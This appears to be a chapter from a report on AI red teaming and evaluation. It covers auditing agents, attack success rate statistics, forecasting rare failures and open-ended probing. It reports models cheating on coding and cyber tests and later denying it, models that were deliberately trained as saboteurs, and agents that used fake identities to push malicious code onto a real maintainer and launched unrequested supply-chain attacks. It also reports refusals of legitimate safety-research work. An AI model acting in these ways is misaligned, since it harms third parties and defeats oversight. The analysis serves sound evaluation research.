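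Researchers can measure an auditing agent's sensitivity by training models to misbehave in known ways and counting how many of these behaviours the agent finds. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that investigated a model with a hidden flaw identified the flaw in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and tended to stick to its first ideas. Combining the findings of many copies raised the figure to 42%. A different agent, which builds a test for a behaviour specified by a researcher, distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it in 88% of runs. A third, designed for broad red teaming, found seven of ten implanted quirks, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, for tests of this kind.

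Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a person and an agent together in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. The agent, Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

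The agent had already flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, which was the evidence the researcher needed, but averaging the scores hid it because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. The scores alone would have revealed all three saboteurs if the comparison had been with the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves less. The experiment used one human auditor and saboteurs that made no effort to hide, so it provides little evidence about models that conceal their intentions.

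A low score can also reflect a weak auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an auditing agent trained for the task and connected to working software agents instead of simulated tools. It produced a harm and risk score of 82.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Petri produced 13.0. With the same tasks and a stronger auditor model, Petri's best score was 12.9. ANCHOR's developers made this comparison, so it needs independent confirmation. But if it is even roughly right, someone using only Petri would have badly underestimated the risk.

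Extra information doesn't necessarily make an auditor better. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that giving Petri's auditor a codebase to work with sometimes reduced how much bad behaviour it drew out. Giving it transcripts of the target model's past behaviour had no convincing benefit.

### How instructions change the result

Both human testers and attacker models start from instructions that someone has written. To find out how much these vary, Feffer and colleagues collected 38 human exercises and 190 automated methods. They identified thirteen dimensions:

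- **The task:** how specific the subject is, how long the instructions are, whether they include examples, and whether they define harm.
- **The testers:** their expertise, their role in the process and their incentives.
- **The conditions:** the system under attack, the rules of conduct, the limits on time or attempts, and whether testers work at the same time.
- **The output:** how evaluators judge it and what format it must follow.

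Instructions for adversarial testing range from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Those for people usually begin with a goal and often list things not to do. Those for models usually assign a role, such as an expert tester, and often tell the model to ignore ethical limits. Two exercises can therefore study the same harm in the same system using instructions that have almost nothing in common.

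The researchers then ran a simulation to see whether the wording of the instructions affects the result. They took five sets of instructions from real human exercises, including Anthropic's, and had a model rewrite each for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. Each type of harm had three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad version named only "physical harm", the middle version named loss of life, and the narrow version added a specific means of causing it.

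This gave 45 sets of instructions. An attacker model wrote 100 attempts for each set and tried them on five target models, making 22,500 simulated attacks. After technical failures, 20,812 results remained. A model judge scored each response on a ten-point scale, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in more detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
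| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The slight recovery for very specific instructions came entirely from psychological harm, where the success rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. For the other two types of harm, it fell each time the instructions became more detailed. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals, while a broad instruction leaves the attacker free to find something the model is less likely to refuse.

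Medium-length instructions did worst. The researchers think this is because short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it plenty of material, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did best after the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

Examples and definitions both make a vague harm more concrete, but they had opposite effects. An example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition may make the request look more like something the target model should refuse.

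The evidence is stronger for specificity than for the other properties because the researchers assigned the level of detail themselves. Examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, so if the sets with examples were better in some other way, the examples would wrongly appear to be the reason. The result for length has a similar weakness, because the researchers measured length afterwards instead of assigning it.

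The effects are also modest. A typical change in the type of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model by 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise's focus matters nearly as much as the model it tests, but both multipliers are rough because the data cover only three types of harm and five target models. In their statistical model, the four properties in the table explained about 6% of the variation in success.

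No people took part in the simulation, so human testers might respond differently to the same changes. All the rates also depend on one judge. The main patterns appeared again when the researchers used a stronger commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

Organisers should publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions. If testers report few psychological harms, the model may be safe in that respect, or the instructions may have directed them to other harms.

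### People and models compared

Recent evidence doesn't support a general rule that automated attacks are of lower quality than human ones, although evaluators could reasonably assume this in 2023. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts at the same challenges and found that automated attempts succeeded more often on most of them, especially those that called for systematic searching. People sometimes did better on challenges that called for creativity. If the users who automated their attempts were also more skilled, part of the difference would come from skill rather than automation.

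Wei and colleagues report a larger gap. With the same number of queries to one open model, their automated system found 47 vulnerabilities and human experts found 12. The system's developers obtained this result on a single model, so it is weak evidence about human experts in general.

It is difficult to compare human and automated attackers fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that an automated method may make far more attempts than a person could, and that people in open competitions range from beginners to experts. An average over all human participants can therefore greatly understate what the best of them can do.

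*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes manual testing as slow, expensive and hard to expand. Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation, which would come to roughly $58,000 to $74,000 for the whole dataset. The competition's prizes work out at about 15 cents per attempt, or just under $5 per success, not counting the cost of building and running the competition. Automated attempts require no payments to testers, though someone still has to read the important results. Anthropic, for example, used an agent to run thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. Evaluators can also repeat the whole exercise whenever a new model comes out.

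Both people and models repeat what works when the incentives favour it. Anthropic's crowdworkers reused templates, and DeepMind's attacker model relied on a single word. People and models also tend to find different failures. In Perez and colleagues' comparison, 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those written by attacker models trained through reinforcement learning. The model-written questions were therefore better at showing when a chatbot turns offensive without provocation.

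A person can behave like a real user or criminal without imitating one, whereas an auditor model may reveal that it is running a test by producing an implausible document or an oddly worded request. Human exercises can be unrealistic too, since organisers often tell participants things that a real attacker would have to discover. Auditor models also make measurement harder when they rewind conversations, because one test then produces several versions of the same exchange. For this reason, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) switches off rewinding in its Petri tests and limits the auditor to 30 turns.

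**Expertise.** Crowdworkers could ask Anthropic's models about weapons, but Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether the crowdworkers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. An attacker model may have more chemistry knowledge than a crowdworker, but it still needs direction. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that experts from different fields have to write the first examples and principles before an automated tool can work in a new area. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation could give people fewer chances to develop this expertise, and argues that it should support human judgement instead of replacing it.

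These differences favour having experts choose the harms and write the instructions, models make most of the attempts, and people check what the models find. The people checking still need protection. Feffer and colleagues encountered stories of murder, abuse and self-harm while reading their simulation's output.

### Does red teaming provide false reassurance?

Critics object that red teaming has too little structure to support strong claims about safety. Feffer and colleagues made this argument in 2024, and *Effective Automation* adds that the field has no standard definition of success. Without one, a developer can announce that experts attacked its model for weeks and leave out what they were looking for, how many attempts they made and what counted as a failure. The announcement may reassure readers, but they cannot tell from it whether the search was careful. The review by Feffer and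 colleagues found published reports that mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

One reply is that organisers can add structure to their exercises and document it. The 2024 critique included a set of questions for organisers to answer about the design of an exercise, and the thirteen dimensions serve a similar purpose. Ganguli and colleagues had already published their instructions, payments, rating scales and doubts, so other researchers can see where their exercise fell short.

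A second reply is that testers who work through a fixed list may never look beyond it. Anthropic kept its brief vague to encourage creativity. Ganguli and colleagues suggest having some testers work from a list of harms while others choose their own targets.

Neither reply shows that a model is safe when testers find nothing. The criticism is much weaker when they do find something, because a harmful output that people have confirmed is a real failure however loosely the organisers planned the exercise. Developers have little incentive to publish such failures, since doing so can embarrass them or help attackers. Ganguli and colleagues therefore call for shared rules on what to release, so that the company whose model failed doesn't decide alone.

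## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is an estimate that depends on four choices by the evaluators: the harmful goals testers pursue, the conditions they work under, the scorer used to determine whether an attempt succeeded, and the rule for combining repeated attempts at the same goal.

The rule for combining the results of repeated attempts can by itself make the reported success rate several times higher or lower. Suppose testers ask the Millbrook chatbot for false election stories, making each of 50 different requests ten times. Of the 500 responses, 30 are harmful. One request produces a harmful story all ten times, 11 others produce the remaining 20 stories between them, and 38 never produce one. The testers could report that 6% of responses were harmful, that 24% of requests worked at least once, or that 2% of requests worked every time.

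Published attack success rates usually count a goal as reached if any attempt works, which is appropriate when an attacker needs only one success. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading because the figure is a share of goals, not of attacks. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal only if every attempt works, a better measure when the attacker needs a dependable method.

### How repeated attempts add up

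If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02 and k = 50, this gives 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

The formula applies to a single request. The results for a set of requests can be very different, because some requests may be much easier to exploit than others. The table shows three imaginary systems with the same single-attempt rate of 2%.

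| System | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request works 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| A fifth of requests work 10% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| 2% of requests always work, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish these systems. An attacker with enough time could get the first system to comply with nearly any request. The developer of the third could fix the problem by finding a few bad requests.

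Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack, and none of their three scorers counted a success on the first try. When they asked for 100 responses to each unchanged request, phrase matching counted a success for 100% of the requests, a trained classifier for 80% and a model judge for 50%. One of the researchers read the responses and, using an informal standard, put the figure at about 42%.

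Some of the gap between scorers probably comes from false alarms, which also accumulate over repeated attempts. If its errors were independent, a judge with a specificity of 97% would flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 78% of the time. A scorer that works well on single responses can therefore be useless for counting requests that worked at least once.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack on another model, Vicuna, succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, while a second succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When they allowed each attack up to five responses, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. This change also cut the second attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

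Testing every request a thousand times is expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer attempts. The obvious method is to measure each request's success rate and put it into the formula. This tends to give too low an answer, because a request that failed 100 times gets a p of zero and stays at zero however many attempts follow. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit a curve, the beta distribution, to the way success chances vary between requests. They then predict the share of requests that will have worked after N attempts from the share after n:

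share after N = 1 − (1 − share after n) × (n/N)^α

Fitting the curve gives α, which determines how quickly the share of requests that have not yet worked falls with more attempts. If 60% of requests have worked after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts that 80% will have worked after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests with three attacks, two target models and two scorers. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. They also estimated how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on 95% of requests, in one case predicting 466 when the true number was 484.

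The curve may not fit every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests worked almost every time, others worked rarely, and many never worked in 100 attempts, a pattern that a single beta distribution cannot describe. A fitted curve also applies only to the requests, attack, target model and scorer that produced it.

### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues ask when a difference between two attack success rates supports a claim that one system is safer or one attack stronger. They distinguish the observed rate from the quantity it estimates, which is the probability of success across all goals of a given kind, under stated conditions and according to the true criterion for harm. They argue that comparing two rates makes sense if the underlying quantities are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence,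 and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Huang's method, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for the other method, GCG. But Huang's team generated 392 responses per request with their own method and selected the most promising one, while GCG got a single final response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

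GCG ran 500 rounds of computation for each request, so an attacker might be able to generate many ordinary responses with the computation needed for one GCG result. A study could defend the comparison on that basis if it measured the computation each method used and matched the totals.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 combinations of settings. The single-attempt rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, changing only at the highest levels of randomness. The share of requests that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random.

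The reason is that randomness changed how the successes were distributed. With little randomness, most requests either nearly always worked or nearly always failed, much as with the third system in the table. More randomness made many of the working requests less reliable but gave many of the failing ones a small chance of success. The average success rate hardly changed, but over 49 attempts a small chance on each became a much larger chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers conclude that the settings made the model look more vulnerable mainly because the evaluators counted the best of many responses.

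This finding casts doubt on some sophisticated attacks. A large comparison of 17 attack methods had allowed each method about 50 attempts but tried the unaltered requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 of those requests and tried each one unaltered 50 times on Llama 2 7B, with highly random settings, and 83% worked at least once. The best attack in the original comparison had a success rate of 88%, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different scorers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone presenting a new attack should show that it beats simple repetition.

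Even a coherent comparison can fail the second condition, validity, for example by including requests that aren't harmful. The same set of 160 includes a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work, which a chatbot could answer without breaking any provider's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in the political activities category, where the original study had reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that answering one request would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

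A scorer can also distort a comparison if its errors differ between systems, even when its overall accuracy is the same on both. In a hypothetical case from the paper, attacks succeed on half of the requests to each of two systems and the scorer is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. Using the same requests, settings and scorer for both systems would not remove this gap.

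Chouldechova and colleagues do not want all red teaming to produce comparable numbers, since some exercises aim only to find examples of failure.

### What zero successes can rule out

If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. Evaluators can calculate an upper bound by finding the rate at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

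For large n, the solution is approximately p = 3/n. No successes in 100 attempts gives an upper 95% bound of about 3%, and no successes in 1,000 gives about 0.3%. Some researchers use a stricter two-sided version, which gives about 3.7/n. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports a bound of 3.6% for a test with no successes, which matches the two-sided version for 100 attempts.

A rate of 0.3% would still produce 3,000 failures across a million similar attempts. The experiment with Llama 2 shows the same thing on a small scale. No successes in 50 single attempts gives an upper bound of about 6% on the success rate of a single attempt. That is compatible with 42% of the requests working at least once in 100 tries.

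The bound requires independent attempts, which repeating the same few requests does not provide. Suppose evaluators test the third system in the table, where 2% of requests always work, by trying 50 random requests 20 times each. They have a 36% chance of picking no vulnerable request and therefore seeing 1,000 failures. The 3/n rule would then put the success rate below 0.3%, when it is actually 2%. For requests like these, n should be the number of requests (50), not the number of attempts (1,000). Missed harms also weaken the bound, which doubles if the scorer catches only half of the harmful outputs.

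Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem. The bound applies to attempts drawn from the same population as those in the test, but an attacker who learns from a refusal can switch to an approach the evaluators never tried. A thousand failed attempts with one method are weak evidence about another. In February 2026, for example, AISI announced an automated attack that could produce general-purpose ways around the safeguards of the best-defended systems. Earlier failed attempts against those systems could not have ruled out such an attack.

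The formula for repeated attempts has the same weakness, because it assumes that p stays constant. An adaptive attacker's chance of success may rise with each attempt, or fall if the developer notices the refused requests and suspends the account.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A developer may test a few thousand requests before release and then receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to bridge that gap by using information that an ordinary test throws away. Two requests may both draw safe answers, yet one may have a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer and the other a 1 in a billion chance. The researchers call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

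1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request, either by sampling many responses or by calculating the model's probability of writing a particular harmful sentence.
2. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
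4. They extend the line to estimate the highest score among a much larger number of requests.

The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Suppose a test of 1,000 requests finds that the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a probability of at least 1 in 100. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests halves the exponent of the probability, so 10^−4 becomes 10^−2 and then 10^−1. The developer should therefore expect the worst of 10,000 requests to work about 10% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 32% of the time.

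Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the untuned versions of both. They had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then made forecasts from small samples and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. So when the forecast is 1%, the true value is often between 0.1% and 10%, which is a rough estimate but much more informative than "no failures found".

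The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all requests, which can be high even if each request is unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

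Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same dangerous information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and searched them for a telling keyword, though finding one is weak evidence that the response would help anyone. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one request would work more than half the time.

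The main assumption is that the test requests come from the same population as the later ones. Jones and colleagues modelled adversaries who don't adapt, and acknowledge that real ones may. The forecast also depends on only ten data points, so an unusual sample can skew it, and a small sample may contain nothing from the dangerous end of the range. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of about 1,000 at most. Extrapolating from 1,000 test requests to a billion would require a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the straight line continues that far.

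### Measuring effort until the first success

Evaluators can instead measure how much work it takes to break a system. This is useful when skilled testers always succeed in the end, since a success rate of 100% for every model doesn't show which is harder to attack. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI says that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. But the expert time needed to get around the safeguards against biological misuse differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

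Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the increase was from ten minutes to seven hours. The time also depends heavily on the subject. For one model, Davies gives about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer that published only the five-hour figure would overstate the model's general security. More recently, the same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

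Another option is to measure how much an attack costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates for four leading models differed by a factor of more than 100. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many harmful requests) that cost less than an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower limit only for the attacks they tried, so a cheaper one may exist.

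Hours and dollars are easier to relate to real attackers than a percentage. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat may stop a curious teenager but not a well-funded group. But the time depends on who is attacking and what they already know. Someone who has just broken a similar model may need only minutes, and once an attacker publishes a working method, using it takes everyone else almost no time or money.

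Luck also affects how long a search takes. If a breakthrough is equally likely at every moment, a single search that took seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. If evaluators ran only one search on each of two equally secure models, the times would differ at least fortyfold about 5% of the time. The difference that AISI found is therefore probably real, but a twofold or threefold difference between single searches would be very little evidence that one model is more secure. Evaluators can get a more reliable estimate by having several teams work separately and reporting every team's time, including those that gave up.

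### What a published rate should disclose

Chouldechova and colleagues often found that studies defined success ambiguously and left the calculation out of their published code. They ran their own experiments partly because the existing records lacked the detail they needed. Their recommendations and those of Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a usable report should include:

- the requests, how the evaluators chose them, and why answering them would be harmful
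- the exact version and settings of the target model, including any filters
- what the attackers knew, which tools they had, and how much time and computing power they used
- the number of attempts at each request and the rule for stopping
- whether the rate counts responses, requests that worked at least once, or requests that worked every time
- the scorer's version, instructions and cutoff, with its error rates for each target model and each attack
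- the result for unaltered requests with the same settings and number of attempts
- the margin of error, and how much the result changed when the evaluators repeated the whole test

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend a curve showing how the rate rises with the number of attempts, because that number can change which of two attacks looks more successful. Evaluators who cannot publish the harmful outputs can still release a table showing whether each attempt succeeded. A reader with such a table for the Millbrook chatbot could calculate all three rates (6%, 24% and 2%) and see that one request accounted for a third of the harmful stories.

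## How open-ended probing finds unexpected failures

A fixed test cannot reveal a failure that none of its items provoke. Suppose the Millbrook chatbot gets a perfect score on a test containing only requests for false election stories. The town clerk then asks it to shorten a genuine notice, and it gives the wrong date for the election. The test missed this mistake because it had no items like the clerk's request.

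A failure during a test can also leave the score unchanged. AISI scores models on its simulated networks by counting the steps of an attack they complete. If a model sent threats to a stranger along the way, it would still get credit for every step, and evaluators would learn about the threats only by reading the record of the run.

Open-ended probing is a way of looking for both kinds of failure.

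### From an oddity to a measured failure

Researchers start by picking an area to probe, often one that existing tests barely cover or where a model has gained a new ability. In April 2026, for example, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out the organisation's name, inferred the identity of one human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. An evaluator would have struggled to list these discoveries in advance.

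For the Millbrook chatbot, the researchers might choose genuine election information, since earlier tests covered only false stories. They collect 40 real notices and ask the chatbot to shorten them, translate them and answer questions about them. They also vary the conversation length and the settings that control randomness, which gives them 400 conversations in total. Where possible they change one thing at a time, because a failure is hard to explain when several things have changed at once.

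Evaluators then read whole transcripts, which include what the user and the model wrote and what any tools returned. A final answer can look fine even if the model did something alarming before reaching it. Agent transcripts can be very long, and AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record. A model can also scan the transcripts, but it mostly finds what its instructions describe, so people should still read some at random.

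In this example, the researchers note 31 oddities. The chatbot left out contact details 14 times and gave a wrong date nine times, and the other eight oddities have nothing obvious in common. Grouping oddities by what went wrong is usually more useful than grouping them by subject, because a wrong date in a bus timetable may have the same cause as a wrong date in an election notice.

Eight of the nine wrong dates came from notices that contained two dates, a registration deadline and election day. The researchers hypothesize that the chatbot drops one date and attaches the other to the wrong event.

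The researchers formed this hypothesis from the nine original errors, so those errors can't confirm it. To test it, they write 50 new notices, each in two versions, one with both dates and one with only election day, and collect two responses to each version. The chatbot gives a wrong date in 18 of 100 responses to the two-date notices and in one of 100 responses to the others, which shows that the failure is real and that the second date triggers it.

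The researchers still need to find out how often these errors occur. They can't use the nine errors in 400 conversations as a rate, because they chose the prompts and may have spent longer on the ones that looked promising. Suppose 15% of a random sample of the clerk's notices contain two dates. The overall rate of wrong dates is then about 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 1%, or 3.6%.

### Cheating in METR's coding tests

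METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, set out to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer.

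The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Counting the runs as failures makes the estimate too low if the model could have done some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes makes it too high if the model couldn't. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

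METR already knew about cheating and had a rule for it, but did not expect enough cheating to make the score unusable.

AISI found the same tendency in different tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model that AISI examined tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is out of scope or explicitly prohibited, so its rates may not be comparable with METR's. But since two organisations found similar behaviour using different tasks and definitions, a quirk of one test suite is unlikely to have caused it.

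The models often failed to admit that they had cheated when AISI questioned them afterwards, so asking a model what it did is a poor substitute for reading the transcript.

### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's cyber tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a failure that its evaluators were not looking for. In July 2026, they were comparing an existing simulated network with a new one and had completed 122 runs on them with seven models. They had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

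On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff read the transcript and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, they reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading of the transcripts.

They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent created several fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

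These counts imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the models would do this elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and it also left accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a single sustained effort.

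AISI gives several causes. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and nobody had told them not to deceive people or use the internet in this way. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task's intended limits. Some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed, so that error can't be the whole explanation. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people and not characters in a test.

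The case shows that models can do this without being asked. It also shows that evaluators can easily miss it, because the alert came from general security monitoring and not from anything built to watch the evaluation. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a run, and is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

### Refusals in a test for sabotage

Researchers can also find one failure while testing for another. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to engage with the work.

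If the researchers had recorded only whether sabotage occurred, a refusal would have looked the same as honest help. The refusals also weaken the main result, because a model that declines a task cannot sabotage it.

### Turning a found failure into a directed test

Once researchers confirm a failure, they can build a test to measure it in other models and notice if it returns.

They first reduce the failure to its essential parts. With the Millbrook chatbot, they delete parts of a failing conversation one at a time and run it again. The error still occurs without the greeting and the town's history, but it disappears when they remove the second date. A short test item takes less compute to run and makes the cause clearer. Some failures can't be shortened much, however. An agent that deceives someone after 200 steps may do so because of everything that happened before.

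Next, they write a criterion. "The chatbot gets dates wrong" is too vague because it leaves unclear whether omitting a date counts. A better criterion is "The response gives a date for an event that differs from the date in the notice." Criteria often need revision once they are in use. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised its account of two related behaviours in GPT-6 Astra. Metagaming is reasoning about how a test grades, rewards or monitors the model. Oversight gaming is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. An evaluator who treated the two as the same would count a model that only mentioned its grading as one that had manipulated it.

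The researchers then generate variants by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the town, and include one-date notices as controls. Without controls, a developer could pass the test by making the chatbot leave out every date. The researchers should also keep some variants private. Suppose the developer retrains the chatbot on the published items, and its error rate on them falls from 18% to zero. If it still gets 12% of the private items wrong, it has mostly learned the published items.

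People then label a sample of responses, and the evaluators use the labels to build a scorer, as described earlier. They add the finished test to the suite they run on every new version.

AISI drew on earlier incidents to test for unrequested supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. It ran the tests in a simulation, so the models could not reach any live system, and switched off the filters that normally block this activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

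A directed test also lets evaluators change the conditions and measure the effect. AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, and GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The model often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

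As with any observed zero, GPT-5.5's result does not show that its true rate is zero. If AISI ran each model 48 times, for example, which would fit the other two percentages, the 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5.5 would extend to about 7%, above GPT-5.6 Sol's observed rate.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two newer models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

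Both sets of results could be right. A directed test measures a failure in the situations its designers built, and "stays within its limits" covers many situations. A developer who ran only one of these tests would have good evidence about that test's scenarios but could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model generally behaves better.

### Estimating what remains unseen

After a period of probing, researchers would like to know how much they have missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 using an idea of Alan Turing's, gives part of the answer:

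chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / failures observed

Suppose researchers have sorted 200 observed failures into types, and 12 of the types have only one example. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%.

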